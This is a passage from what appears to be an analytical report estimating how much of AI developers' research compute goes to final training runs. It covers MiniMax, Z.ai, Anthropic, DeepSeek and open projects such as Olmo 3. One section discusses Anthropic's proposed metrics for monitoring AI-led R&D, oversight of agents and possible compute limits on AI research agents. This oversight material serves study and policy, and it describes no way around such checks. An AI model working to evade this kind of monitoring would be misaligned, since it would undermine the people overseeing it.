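Nobody outside MiniMax knows how much of its research compute went to video. If video took a third of all R&D compute, in line with Hailuo's share of revenue, final runs would be about 18% of the compute for everything else, and the multiple would be 5.5. If video took 45%, the same as Hailuo 02's part of the final runs, the share would be 22% again. The test therefore shows that the apparent gap between MiniMax and Z.ai depends heavily on Hailuo 02, whose cost is a guess within a factor of ten, but not that the share for MiniMax's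 language and speech models was as low as 12%.

### Utilisation, price and the width of the ranges

Even without Hailuo, the top of MiniMax's range is 3.7 times the bottom. Nearly all of this spread comes from uncertainty about utilisation and price. Denain and Wu treat the ends of their main ranges for utilisation (15–35%) and price ($1.50–$3) as 10th and 90th percentiles. Combining the two ranges by the logarithmic method used for GPT-4.5, and widening the result from an 80% to a 90% interval, gives a top about 4 times the bottom. More exact information about the models would therefore do little to narrow the estimate.

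In their text, Denain and Wu give numerical ranges only for Hailuo 02 and for MiniMax without Hailuo. The other ranges can be approximated because the same assumptions about utilisation and price apply to both companies. If Z.ai's range is proportionally as wide as MiniMax's without Hailuo, it runs from about 6% to 24%, or multiples of 4 to 16. If Hailuo's additional uncertainty is independent, the range for MiniMax with Hailuo is roughly 10% to 50%. A minority share is therefore close to certain for Z.ai if the total is even approximately right, but only very likely for MiniMax.

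The assumed price can also distort the share, because R is what the companies actually paid, while F is what their final runs would have cost at an assumed market price. If MiniMax had a discount and paid $1.20 per GPU-hour, pricing its final runs at about $2.10, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, would overstate F by 75%. The true share would then be 13% instead of 22.6%. If chips were scarce and MiniMax paid more than the assumed price, F and the share would be understated.

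A further uncertainty is that Denain and Wu give two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% and 1–10%, and it is unclear which produced the published results. The geometric midpoints are 10% and about 3%, so the same reinforcement learning costs roughly three times as much under the second range. If the published results use the higher range and reinforcement learning made up a tenth of the cost of Z.ai's final runs, switching to the lower range would raise the total cost of those runs by a little over a fifth and the share from 12.3% to 15%. If the published share already uses the lower range, switching to the higher one would reduce it to about 11.5%, on the same assumption about reinforcement learning's part of the cost.

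Denain and Wu also leave out models that the companies trained for particular customers and never released. They expect this to matter little, because such models were probably small modifications of the public ones. If a company did train a large private model from scratch, its final run would be counted in the remainder, and the published share would be too low. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes both companies as spending much more on experiment compute than on final runs, but the remainder also covers other work and idle chips, as it does at OpenAI, and could also include private final runs.

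### What the companies have reported since

Later accounts show that R&D spending kept rising, but they no longer give a separate figure for computing. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports R&D expenses of RMB 3.18 billion for 2025, up 45%, and attributes the increase to staff costs and fees for outside computing. The staff costs include share-based pay, which grew by RMB 535 million across the whole company, while R&D expenses grew by RMB 985 million. Spending on computing may therefore have grown by much more or much less than 45%.

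Z.ai spent at least RMB 1.82 billion ($252 million) of its 2025 R&D expenses on something other than pay. That is the amount left after subtracting everything it paid its employees that year, in research or not, which came to RMB 1.36 billion including shares. Most of the remainder was presumably computing, though it also includes depreciation and bought-in services such as data cleaning.

The same method gives a tighter result for MiniMax. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports R&D expenses of $296.9 million, up from $124.3 million a year earlier, and attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. Pay for the whole company came to $68.9 million, so at least $228 million of R&D expenses went to other things. In the first nine months of 2025, travel, professional fees and other small items made up less than 2% of R&D expenses.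 MiniMax must therefore have spent at least about $220 million on R&D compute in six months, well above the $180 million it spent in the twelve months that Denain and Wu examined.

It is unknown whether final runs grew as fast. MiniMax released a new language model, M3, in the first half of 2026, and a video model, H3, shortly afterwards. H3 has open weights, so anyone can count its parameters. That should make its final run easier to estimate than Hailuo 02's, although the amount of training data matters just as much. MiniMax's total research computing may become harder to estimate, however. Property, plant and equipment on its balance sheet rose from $1.6 million to $74.9 million in six months. If much of that is servers, MiniMax no longer rents all its computing, and its cloud bill will leave out part of its research computing, as Z.ai's already does.

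Listings in mainland China may provide more detailed figures. According to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026), Z.ai plans a second listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, mainly to pay for model development, and MiniMax is exploring one too. A new prospectus that listed computing costs separately would allow a second estimate for the same company and show whether its share is stable from year to year.

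## Anthropic: what its IPO filing and compute reports disclose

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is far larger than MiniMax or Z.ai, but like them, it had to disclose its accounts before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before an initial public offering (IPO), with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. It filed an amendment with third-quarter results a week later. The two documents give firm totals for Anthropic's computing spending, but no cost for any final training run. Anthropic also keeps the size of its models and their training data secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of operations used in training the way Denain and Wu did for most of the Chinese models.

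### Spending from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent that much about every four days.

Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and about $2.7 billion for inference. The filing uses a single category, compute and infrastructure expense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts this expense at $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026. Sacra, citing the amendment to the filing, gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025.

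Most of the missing quarters can be calculated by subtraction. Sacra calculates that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense, which can be used to separate that quarter from the first. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion, so the expense was about $5.6 billion.

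| Period | Compute spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | Full-year figure |
| January–June 2025 | $2.33 billion | Filing |
| July–September 2025 | $2.05 billion | Nine months minus first half |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.4 billion | Press total for 2025 minus nine months |
| January–March 2026 | about $3.4 billion | First half minus second quarter |
| April–June 2026 | about $5.6 billion | Revenue divided by 2.08 |
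| July–September 2026 | $9.86 billion | Amended filing |

In the press reports, Anthropic's training and inference costs for 2025 add up to $6.8 billion. Subtracting the nine months covered by the filing leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which falls between the figures for the quarters before and after it. The reported figures therefore probably cover roughly the same costs as the filing, though they could be wrong by a few hundred million dollars and still fit this pattern.

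Spending on compute grew by about 78% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the amount of computing grew by less. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute under short-term commitments. According to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. If the premium was 50%, the $5.0 billion bought what $3.3 billion would have bought at long-term prices, and the quarter's $9.9 billion of compute would have cost $8.2 billion at those prices. If Anthropic also used no short-term compute in the second quarter, the amount of computing grew by 48%. Part of the growth may be a response to AI assistance, since Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that more productive researchers give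 Anthropic reason to buy more compute for their experiments.

The premium also affects estimates of a final run's share of compute spending. An outsider who prices the run at long-term rates will underestimate its cost and its share if it used some of the expensive short-term chips. If the run used only long-term capacity, those rates are right, but its share of spending will be smaller than its share of computing. Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct. According to Rijo, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. As these take effect, the price Anthropic pays for an hour of computing may change considerably from year to year, making comparisons in dollars less reliable.

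### How the bill divides between R&D and serving customers

Most of the $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A third of the bill is $2.98 billion. If everything else was R&D, then

R > $8.945 billion − $2.98 billion ≈ $5.96 billion.

On that reading, Anthropic spent at least 45% more on R&D compute in six months than the $4.1 billion it reportedly spent on training in all of 2025. The estimate is less certain if the bill includes a third category, such as computing for staff outside research. "Most" would then mean only that R&D took more than half the bill, or more than $4.5 billion.

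The amount for serving customers is an estimate, since no invoice would show it. When chips switch between serving and R&D, as they do at MiniMax, a company has to decide how to divide the cost of the time they spend idle or in reserve. Dividing it in proportion to hours of actual use would spread it across both. Assigning the full cost of capacity held ready for peak demand to serving would make serving look more expensive and R&D cheaper.

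Anthropic had the same incentive as MiniMax to keep the serving figure low, but it had less to gain. Moving a tenth of its total compute bill from R&D to serving would have reduced its gross profit by about $0.9 billion, on revenue of $16.3 billion. The same change would lower the minimum for its R&D compute from $5.96 billion to about $5.1 billion, which would not alter the overall conclusion.

R&D's share of the spending also seems to have grown. Inference made up about 40% of the reported spending for 2025, but less than a third in the first half of 2026. This is surprising at first, because first-half revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and more customers should need more chips. Anthropic may have earned much more from each hour of serving, or increased its research even faster than its sales. A change in how it assigns shared chips could also explain the difference,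 so the two percentages are weak evidence that R&D's share really grew.

The R&D part covers more than the search for a recipe. It presumably includes the now substantial cost of running Claude for Anthropic's own researchers. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at once on just one of the company's internal platforms, according to a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum (박 2026, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*). As at OpenAI, computing for such agents adds to R without adding to F.

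### Compute allocation in one week of July 2026

The forum post summarises Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026, just after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic proposed three measurements that would let outsiders follow the pace of development: how much AI R&D AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers use their compute. It included the last because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

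Anthropic found that about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety research in the week from July 13 to July 20. It also gave a figure of about 12%, which news reports describe in two incompatible ways. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, and the Korean summary both describe it as the share of AI-led R&D compute that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all AI R&D compute that went to AI-led work.

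The Chinese and Korean accounts are more detailed and appeared within a day of Anthropic's post, which favours their reading. But EconoTimes mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company that wanted such a limit would naturally measure that share.

The two readings have more in common than they appear to. Let a be the fraction of R&D compute that went to AI-led work. If 12% of that compute was for safety, it amounts to 0.12a of all R&D compute. This cannot be more than the 6% that safety research received in total:

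0.12a ≤ 0.06, so a ≤ 0.5.

AI-led work therefore used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute on one reading, and 12% on the other. On both readings, at least about half went to work that people still led.

The same post's better-known figure, that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, measures tasks instead of chips, so it doesn't show how Anthropic divides its compute. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into a hierarchy, and had Claude judge how far AI had taken over each kind. "Leading" meant that AI did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. A task's share of researchers' work can differ greatly from its share of compute, since one training run can occupy thousands of chips with only a few people watching it.

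Anthropic regards 6% as a conservative estimate for safety. The figure excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, which are models that screen for harmful use. Anthropic also notes that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, which suggests that "AI R&D compute" in the measurement includes the training of Claude itself. However, the published categories do not separate that training from experiments, because they sort compute by purpose and by who led the work.

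Even with such a category, one week would be a poor guide to the final-run share, because experiments go on all year while a final run takes a large part of a company's chips for a few months. Suppose a final run was using 30% of R&D compute that week. Once it ended, and before other work took over the chips, the final-run share would have fallen to zero, and the same safety research would have made up 8.6% of the compute in use (6 divided by 70) instead of 6%.

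Anthropic spent an average of $750 million a week on compute in the third quarter. If R&D took two-thirds of that, as in the first half of the year, one week of R&D compute cost about $500 million, including about $30 million for safety research. Epoch AI's central estimate for the entire final training run of GPT-4.5 is lower, at $400 million. Anthropic's spending was rising, so a week in July probably cost somewhat less than the quarterly average.

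### The missing cost of Claude's final runs

Anthropic's accounts give a range for R, but calculating the final-run share also requires F, the cost of the final run. The closest published figure comes from Amodei, who said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That figure is too old to compare with 2026 spending.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to withhold more recent figures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would presumably withhold the cost of a final run for the same reason, since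 a competitor could use it to estimate how large a model Anthropic had trained.

Proposals for more disclosure would not necessarily reveal what share of compute goes to final training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies report how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the reports. Their hypothetical example assigns 64% of compute to capabilities R&D, 4% to other R&D, 19% to serving customers, 4% to safety classifiers and 7% to idle chips. The 64% includes both final runs and the experiments behind them, so a regulator would need to ask for the final-run share separately.

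The accounts do show how a bound would follow if F became public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the final runs matching Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 cost $1 billion in total. R&D compute was more than $5.96 billion if the bill has only two parts, and it cannot have been more than the whole $8.945 billion. The final-run share would then lie between

$1 billion / $8.945 billion ≈ 11% and $1 billion / $5.96 billion ≈ 17%,

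and the development multiple between 6 and 9. If R&D took only a little more than half the bill, the share could be as high as 22% and the multiple as low as 4.5. The result scales directly with F, so final runs of $2 billion would double each of these shares and halve each multiple. Nothing in the filing makes $1 billion more likely than $300 million or $2 billion.

For final runs to be the larger part of Anthropic's R&D compute spending, they would have had to cost at least $3 billion in six months, again assuming the bill has only two parts. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 340,000 H100s running continuously for the whole period. It is more than six times the estimated cost of all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024. Anthropic could have afforded this, so its accounts do not rule it out, but it would differ sharply from what Epoch AI and Denain and Wu found at the other three companies.

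The choice of period would affect Anthropic's share far more than it affected MiniMax's. Anthropic's total bill was $8.9 billion for the first two quarters of 2026 and $15.4 billion for the second and third. The same $1 billion of final runs is 11% of the earlier total and 6.5% of the later one. An estimator would therefore need each run's dates as well as its cost, because at this rate of growth a one-quarter timing error changes the multiple by about 70%.

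## DeepSeek-V3: a published price for the final run alone

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that began inside the hedge fund High-Flyer, has published an itemised cost for one final training run, which Anthropic's accounts don't include. Unlike Anthropic, DeepSeek has not published a total for computing to compare this with. The run produced DeepSeek-V3, an open-weights language model released in December 2024. A month later, the figure of about $5.6 million was in headlines around the world, often described as the cost of building the model.

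### The cost table

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU hours that each stage of training took on Nvidia's H800 chips and prices them at an assumed rental rate of $2 per GPU hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

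The arithmetic is right, and the hours agree with other details DeepSeek gives. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, which comes to 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s.

The implied speed is plausible too. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so by the usual approximation its pretraining took

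6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, this is 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second on each chip, or 35% of the H800's peak for 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so the true utilisation was between 17% and 35%. That is within the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours with its own formulas, within about 10% of DeepSeek's total. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a price of less than $1.20 an hour.

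All these checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens. Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that anyone can verify the size of the model but not the amount of data. DeepSeek did not rent the servers, so the $5.6 million is what the run would have cost on rented chips, as Data Center Dynamics noted at the time. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the same chip-hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

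Immediately after giving the total, DeepSeek states that it covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. The technical report describes a few of those ablations in enough detail to estimate their cost. To test two of V3's features (predicting more than one token ahead, and a new way of balancing work across the parts of the model), DeepSeek trained models with and without each feature at two sizes, eight models in all. The four small ones had 2.4 billion active parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens each. The four large ones had 20.9 billion and trained on 540 or 578 billion tokens each. Multiplying active parameters by tokens for each model and adding the results gives about 11% of the same product for V3's pretraining. If the eight models trained as efficiently as V3, they took roughly 290,000 GPU-hours,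 or nearly $600,000.

The project multiple for V3 was therefore at least 1.1. It was surely much higher, because these eight runs settled only two questions, and DeepSeek had little reason to write up failed ideas.

The 5,000 GPU hours for post-training, about two and a half hours on the cluster, also look incomplete. DeepSeek generated V3's reasoning examples with an internal version of R1, its later reasoning model, and trained specialised models for fields such as coding and mathematics to turn R1's long answers into shorter ones. The 5,000 hours presumably cover only the last steps on V3 itself, so the table omits almost all the work behind V3's reasoning ability.

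### How the figure spread

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) is typical of what people wrote in the weeks after R1 came out in January 2025. It puts the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. That ratio implies that a comparable model cost about $280 million, far more than the figures for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The middle estimate for GPT-4o's final run, using Epoch AI's range, is about $50 million. Amodei wrote that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. At $30 million, Sonnet would have cost between five and six times as much as V3.

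The larger gaps came from comparing V3's final run with everything that American companies spend. Amodei was answering one such comparison, the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost its American rivals billions. He accepted the $6 million figure but objected to the comparison. He argued that all these companies have many more chips than they use for their headline models, and that they use the rest for research and for larger models that are not ready or needed more than one attempt. In this report's terms, people were comparing DeepSeek's F with other companies' R.

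By then the misreading had moved markets. According to CTV News, DeepSeek's releases led investors around the world to sell technology shares, and Nvidia's fell by about 17%. People have continued to cite the figure since. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own model, lists $5.576 million for V3 in a column headed "Cost", which a ministry could easily take for a budget. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, cites the same number as its example of developers reducing a model's cost to a single dollar figure.

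### DeepSeek's chips and total spending

The best-known fuller estimate of DeepSeek's costs was published on 31 January 2025 by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. According to Amodei's summary of the firm's reporting, the rest were H20s, a version for the Chinese market that is less efficient for training. Patel and colleagues put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Amodei estimates that the 50,000 chips cost about $1 billion, but this does not confirm the number of chips, which he took from press reports and warned might be wrong.

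None of the parties was neutral. Amodei runs a direct competitor, and he wrote his essay to defend American export controls on chips. His case is stronger if DeepSeek needed a great many chips and if its savings on training were modest, and a low figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes those savings look smaller. He does know what Sonnet cost, whereas he was judging DeepSeek from outside. SemiAnalysis sells its research, including the detailed model behind the chip count, so most readers cannot check the estimate. DeepSeek benefits from a reputation for efficiency. It would also have had good reason to keep quiet about any H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. (Nvidia's position was that DeepSeek had complied fully with the export controls.)

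The $1.6 billion and the $5.6 million measure different things, though TechSpot and others treat them as competing estimates of the same cost. The first figure buys servers that last for years, while the second pays for the use of 2,048 chips for 57 days. High-Flyer also shares the servers, and Patel and colleagues list trading and serving customers among their uses. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 287, but this ratio doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent on development for each dollar it spent on the final run.

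The estimate of the fleet's cost is compatible with DeepSeek's price for the run. If the servers last four years and the $944 million covers the same period, owning and running the fleet costs about $636 million a year. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million GPU-hours in a year, so each hour costs about $1.45. At that rate, V3's final run would have cost about $4 million.

A proper comparison would put both sides in hours of use:

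R = chips × hours × fraction of time spent on R&D × price per GPU-hour

If the same price applies to the final run, the price cancels when R is divided by F, and the ratio depends only on GPU-hours. The table below shows the ratio for one year if the chips were used only for R&D.

| Chips | GPU-hours in a year | Value at $2 an hour | Ratio to V3's final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (the cluster that trained V3) | 18 million | $36 million | 6 |
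| 10,000 (the estimated H800s) | 88 million | $175 million | 31 |
| 20,000 (adding the H100s) | 175 million | $350 million | 63 |
| 50,000 (adding the H20s) | 438 million | $876 million | 157 |

Most of these ratios probably overstate DeepSeek's company-wide multiple. F omits its other final runs that year, R includes chip time spent on trading and customers, and an H20 is worth less than $2 an hour for training. DeepSeek may also have acquired many of the chips too late to use them for a full year. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for the V3 project of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, a range nearly as wide as the one in the table.

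The case therefore provides a well-documented F, uncertain mainly in the price per GPU-hour, but no reliable R. Patel and colleagues are right that the final run was a small part of what DeepSeek spent, but their evidence doesn't show whether the multiple is 5 or 50. Better data on how many chips DeepSeek had would not settle this either, because nobody outside the company knows how the chips were used.

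### What R1 added to the cost

DeepSeek later published a second cost table, for R1, in the supplementary material to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025). An updated version of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the same breakdown.

| Step | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
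| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Both models started from the weights of V3's base version, the model before post-training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. It put R1 through a longer sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which made R1's answers more readable and more useful outside mathematics and code.

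The $294,000 is about 5% of the cost of V3. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A developer that already had V3's base weights and knew DeepSeek's method could have made that improvement for about $200,000. Without the weights, it would have had to spend about $5.8 million, even if it knew exactly how to train both models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* added the base model's cost of roughly $6 million to R1's, but thectatement "R1 cost $294,000" can mislead readers in the same way as V3's figure.

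Like V3's table, this one leaves out the hours spent on earlier experiments. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and moved to the full-sized model because the results were promising. The $294,000 is the cost of this step for a developer that already knows how to do it. It doesn't measure what the weights are worth to someone who lacks that knowledge.

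In January 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek left R1's computing out of the original paper because the figure would have revealed more chips than its public story allowed. The table showed that this guess was wrong, because the runs DeepSeek eventually disclosed used 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. Amodei was closer when he wrote that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". He expected this to be temporary, because reinforcement learning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and companies would soon scale it up. They have since done so, and reinforcement learning for Reflection's Beam may have taken nearly 50 times as many GPU-hours as R1's total, on faster chips.

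### The 2026 models and accounts

The costs of DeepSeek's newer models are harder to establish, because the introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no cost table like V3's. The paper covers V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and V4-Flash, which has 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. By the usual approximation, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro, three times as much as for V3, and 2.5 × 10^24 for V4-Flash. If DeepSeek got as much useful work from each chip-hour as it had with V3, the two runs together would need about 10 million H800-hours and cost about $20 million at the same hourly price.

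It is also less clear where V4's final runs begin and end. DeepSeek never had to roll V3's training back to an earlier saved state, but V4's training became unstable at times, and DeepSeek had to roll it back and repeat some of the computation. For post-training, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, including mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The experts' weights are not in the released model, but training them was a planned step in producing it, so an estimator could reasonably include that training in F or leave it out. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a second version of V4's attention mechanism, and developing it must have taken computing that no estimate of V4's final runs would include.

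Citing The Information, 黄 (2026) reports in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion in the first seven months of 2026 (roughly $170 million and $1.5 billion at 7.2 yuan to the dollar). Both sums mix server rental with purchases of chips and other equipment, so they are no more usable as R than the $1.6 billion was. According to the same article, DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan and a net loss of about 715 million in those seven months. Unless it had large income from elsewhere, its expenses were therefore about 1.2 billion yuan, a ninth of its infrastructure spending. Most of the 11 billion must have gone on equipment whose cost DeepSeek will record over several years.

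Those expenses, about $165 million, also suggest a rough ceiling for R over the seven months, because they include pay and the cost of serving customers as well as R&D compute. Dividing that ceiling by $20 million for pretraining V4 gives a multiple of at most about 8. This estimate is too uncertain to rely on, because part of V4's training probably happened before January, and if High-Flyer still lets DeepSeek use its chips, their cost may not appear in DeepSeek's accounts.

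A prospectus could settle much of this, as it did for MiniMax and Z.ai. *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (TechNode, 2026) reported in July that DeepSeek had begun preparing for a listing in mainland China. By September, according to 黄, it had chosen CITIC Securities to handle a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. If the prospectus separates research computing from equipment purchases and the cost of serving customers, DeepSeek would be the first developer with both a published R and its own published costs for final runs, though the costs published so far are for models from 2024 and 2025.

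## Projects that published their experiment costs: SmolLM3, OLMo, BLOOM and OPT

DeepSeek published the cost of a final run but not of the experiments behind it. A few open projects have published both, with most figures taken from logs, so calculating their project multiples involves much less guesswork. Most of these multiples fall between 1.5 and 3, well below the company-wide figures of about 4 to 10. But a single project can also have a high multiple. Olmo 3, which has the most detailed accounts of these projects, has a multiple of 5.6, higher than MiniMax's for the whole company.

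| Project | Size of largest model | Unit of measurement | Project multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion parameters | GPU-hours | about 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | GPU-hours | 5.6 |
| Earlier OLMo models | 13 billion | electricity | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | carbon emissions | 2.7 |
| OPT (2022) | 175 billion | developer's rough estimate | 2 or 3 |
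| LISA (2018) | small enough for one GPU | GPU-hours | 2,000 |

### SmolLM3

Ablations and debugging for SmolLM3 took more than 160,000 GPU-hours, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, an online summary of Hugging Face's playbook. That was more than half as much as the final run, which therefore took less than about 320,000 GPU-hours. Ablations, debugging and the final run together took at least 1.5 times as many GPU-hours as the final run alone.

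The ratio of total compute to the final run's compute could be higher, at about 1.7. By the usual approximation, training 3 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The final run would have needed about 220,000 GPU-hours for this if it used its chips as efficiently as the ablation model did, at about a quarter of their peak speed. SmolLM3's experiments cost between half and three-quarters as much as its final run, so the project doesn't fit the summary's claim that experiments are often the most expensive part.

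The restart wasted the compute spent on the first 1 trillion tokens, which was 20,000 to 29,000 GPU-hours, or about an eleventh of a full run. The likely cause was a bug in tensor parallelism, a technique that splits each layer's computation across several chips. Hugging Face says the bug was subtle and harmed training without being obvious. A model with 1 billion parameters fits on a single chip, so small ablations can run without tensor parallelism, in which case they would not reveal such a bug.

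If the 160,000 hours include the discarded training, over 130,000 remain for everything else. That is enough for about 450 of the team's standard ablations, or about 65 tests of the full-sized model on 100 billion tokens. The total presumably leaves out the compute used for two earlier generations of SmolLM and for FineWeb-Edu, a training dataset that Hugging Face had already built.

### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used 8.34 million H100-hours to develop Olmo 3, including 1.49 million for final runs. Morrison and colleagues divide the hours by stage, so readers can calculate the ratio of total to final-run hours for each.

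| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 14 |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 2,000 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 12 |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 5.6 |

Pretraining has the lowest multiple, but its experiments still took more hours than those of any other stage. Mid-training experiments took nearly as many, although the final mid-training runs were short. The developers first tested individual data sources, then trained models on candidate mixtures and checked each model's quality and how well it responded to post-training. These experiments took 2.4 million hours, about 500 times as many as the smaller model's main mid-training run.

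The final runs in the table produced models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each in a reasoning version (Think) and an ordinary version (Instruct). For the 32-billion model, the developers twice trained two copies and merged them. Both copies count as final runs, which seems right because both contributed to the released weights. The final runs exclude seven experimental 7-billion models, called RL-Zero, that the institute also released. Reinforcement learning for the 7-billion Think model used about 10,000 GPU-hours. If each RL-Zero model used as many, and the development total already includes them, reclassifying them as final runs would lower the multiple only to about 5.4.

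Synthetic data has a larger effect on the multiple. The 5.6 leaves out the 4.9 million hours spent generating it on AMD chips, but electricity use allows a rough comparison. Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating the data caused 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, against 647 tonnes for all the final runs. They assume the same emissions per kilowatt-hour for both, so generating the data used slightly more electricity than the final runs. Including it raises the multiple, measured in electricity, from 5.3 to 6.3.

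At $2 an hour, the H100 time cost about $16.7 million, including $3 million for final runs. The technical report, *Olmo 3*, gives a cost of $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter Think model alone, which is the price of 1,024 H100s for the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. That is a little more than the final runs cost, which was about $2.4 million based on the hours that Morrison and colleagues list. The higher figure counts all 1,024 chips for the whole period, but training used only half of them for the first nine and a half days. It also covers nine days of post-training that included repeated runs to compare settings.

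Morrison and colleagues consider their result consistent with Denain and Wu's, because development took 82% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours and an estimated 77% to 90% of R&D compute spending at the three companies. The similarity is not confirmation, because the 82% describes one project and the 77% to 90% describes companies. The institute-wide multiple would be higher than 5.6 if the institute also used compute for research that led to no release.

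### The earlier OLMo models

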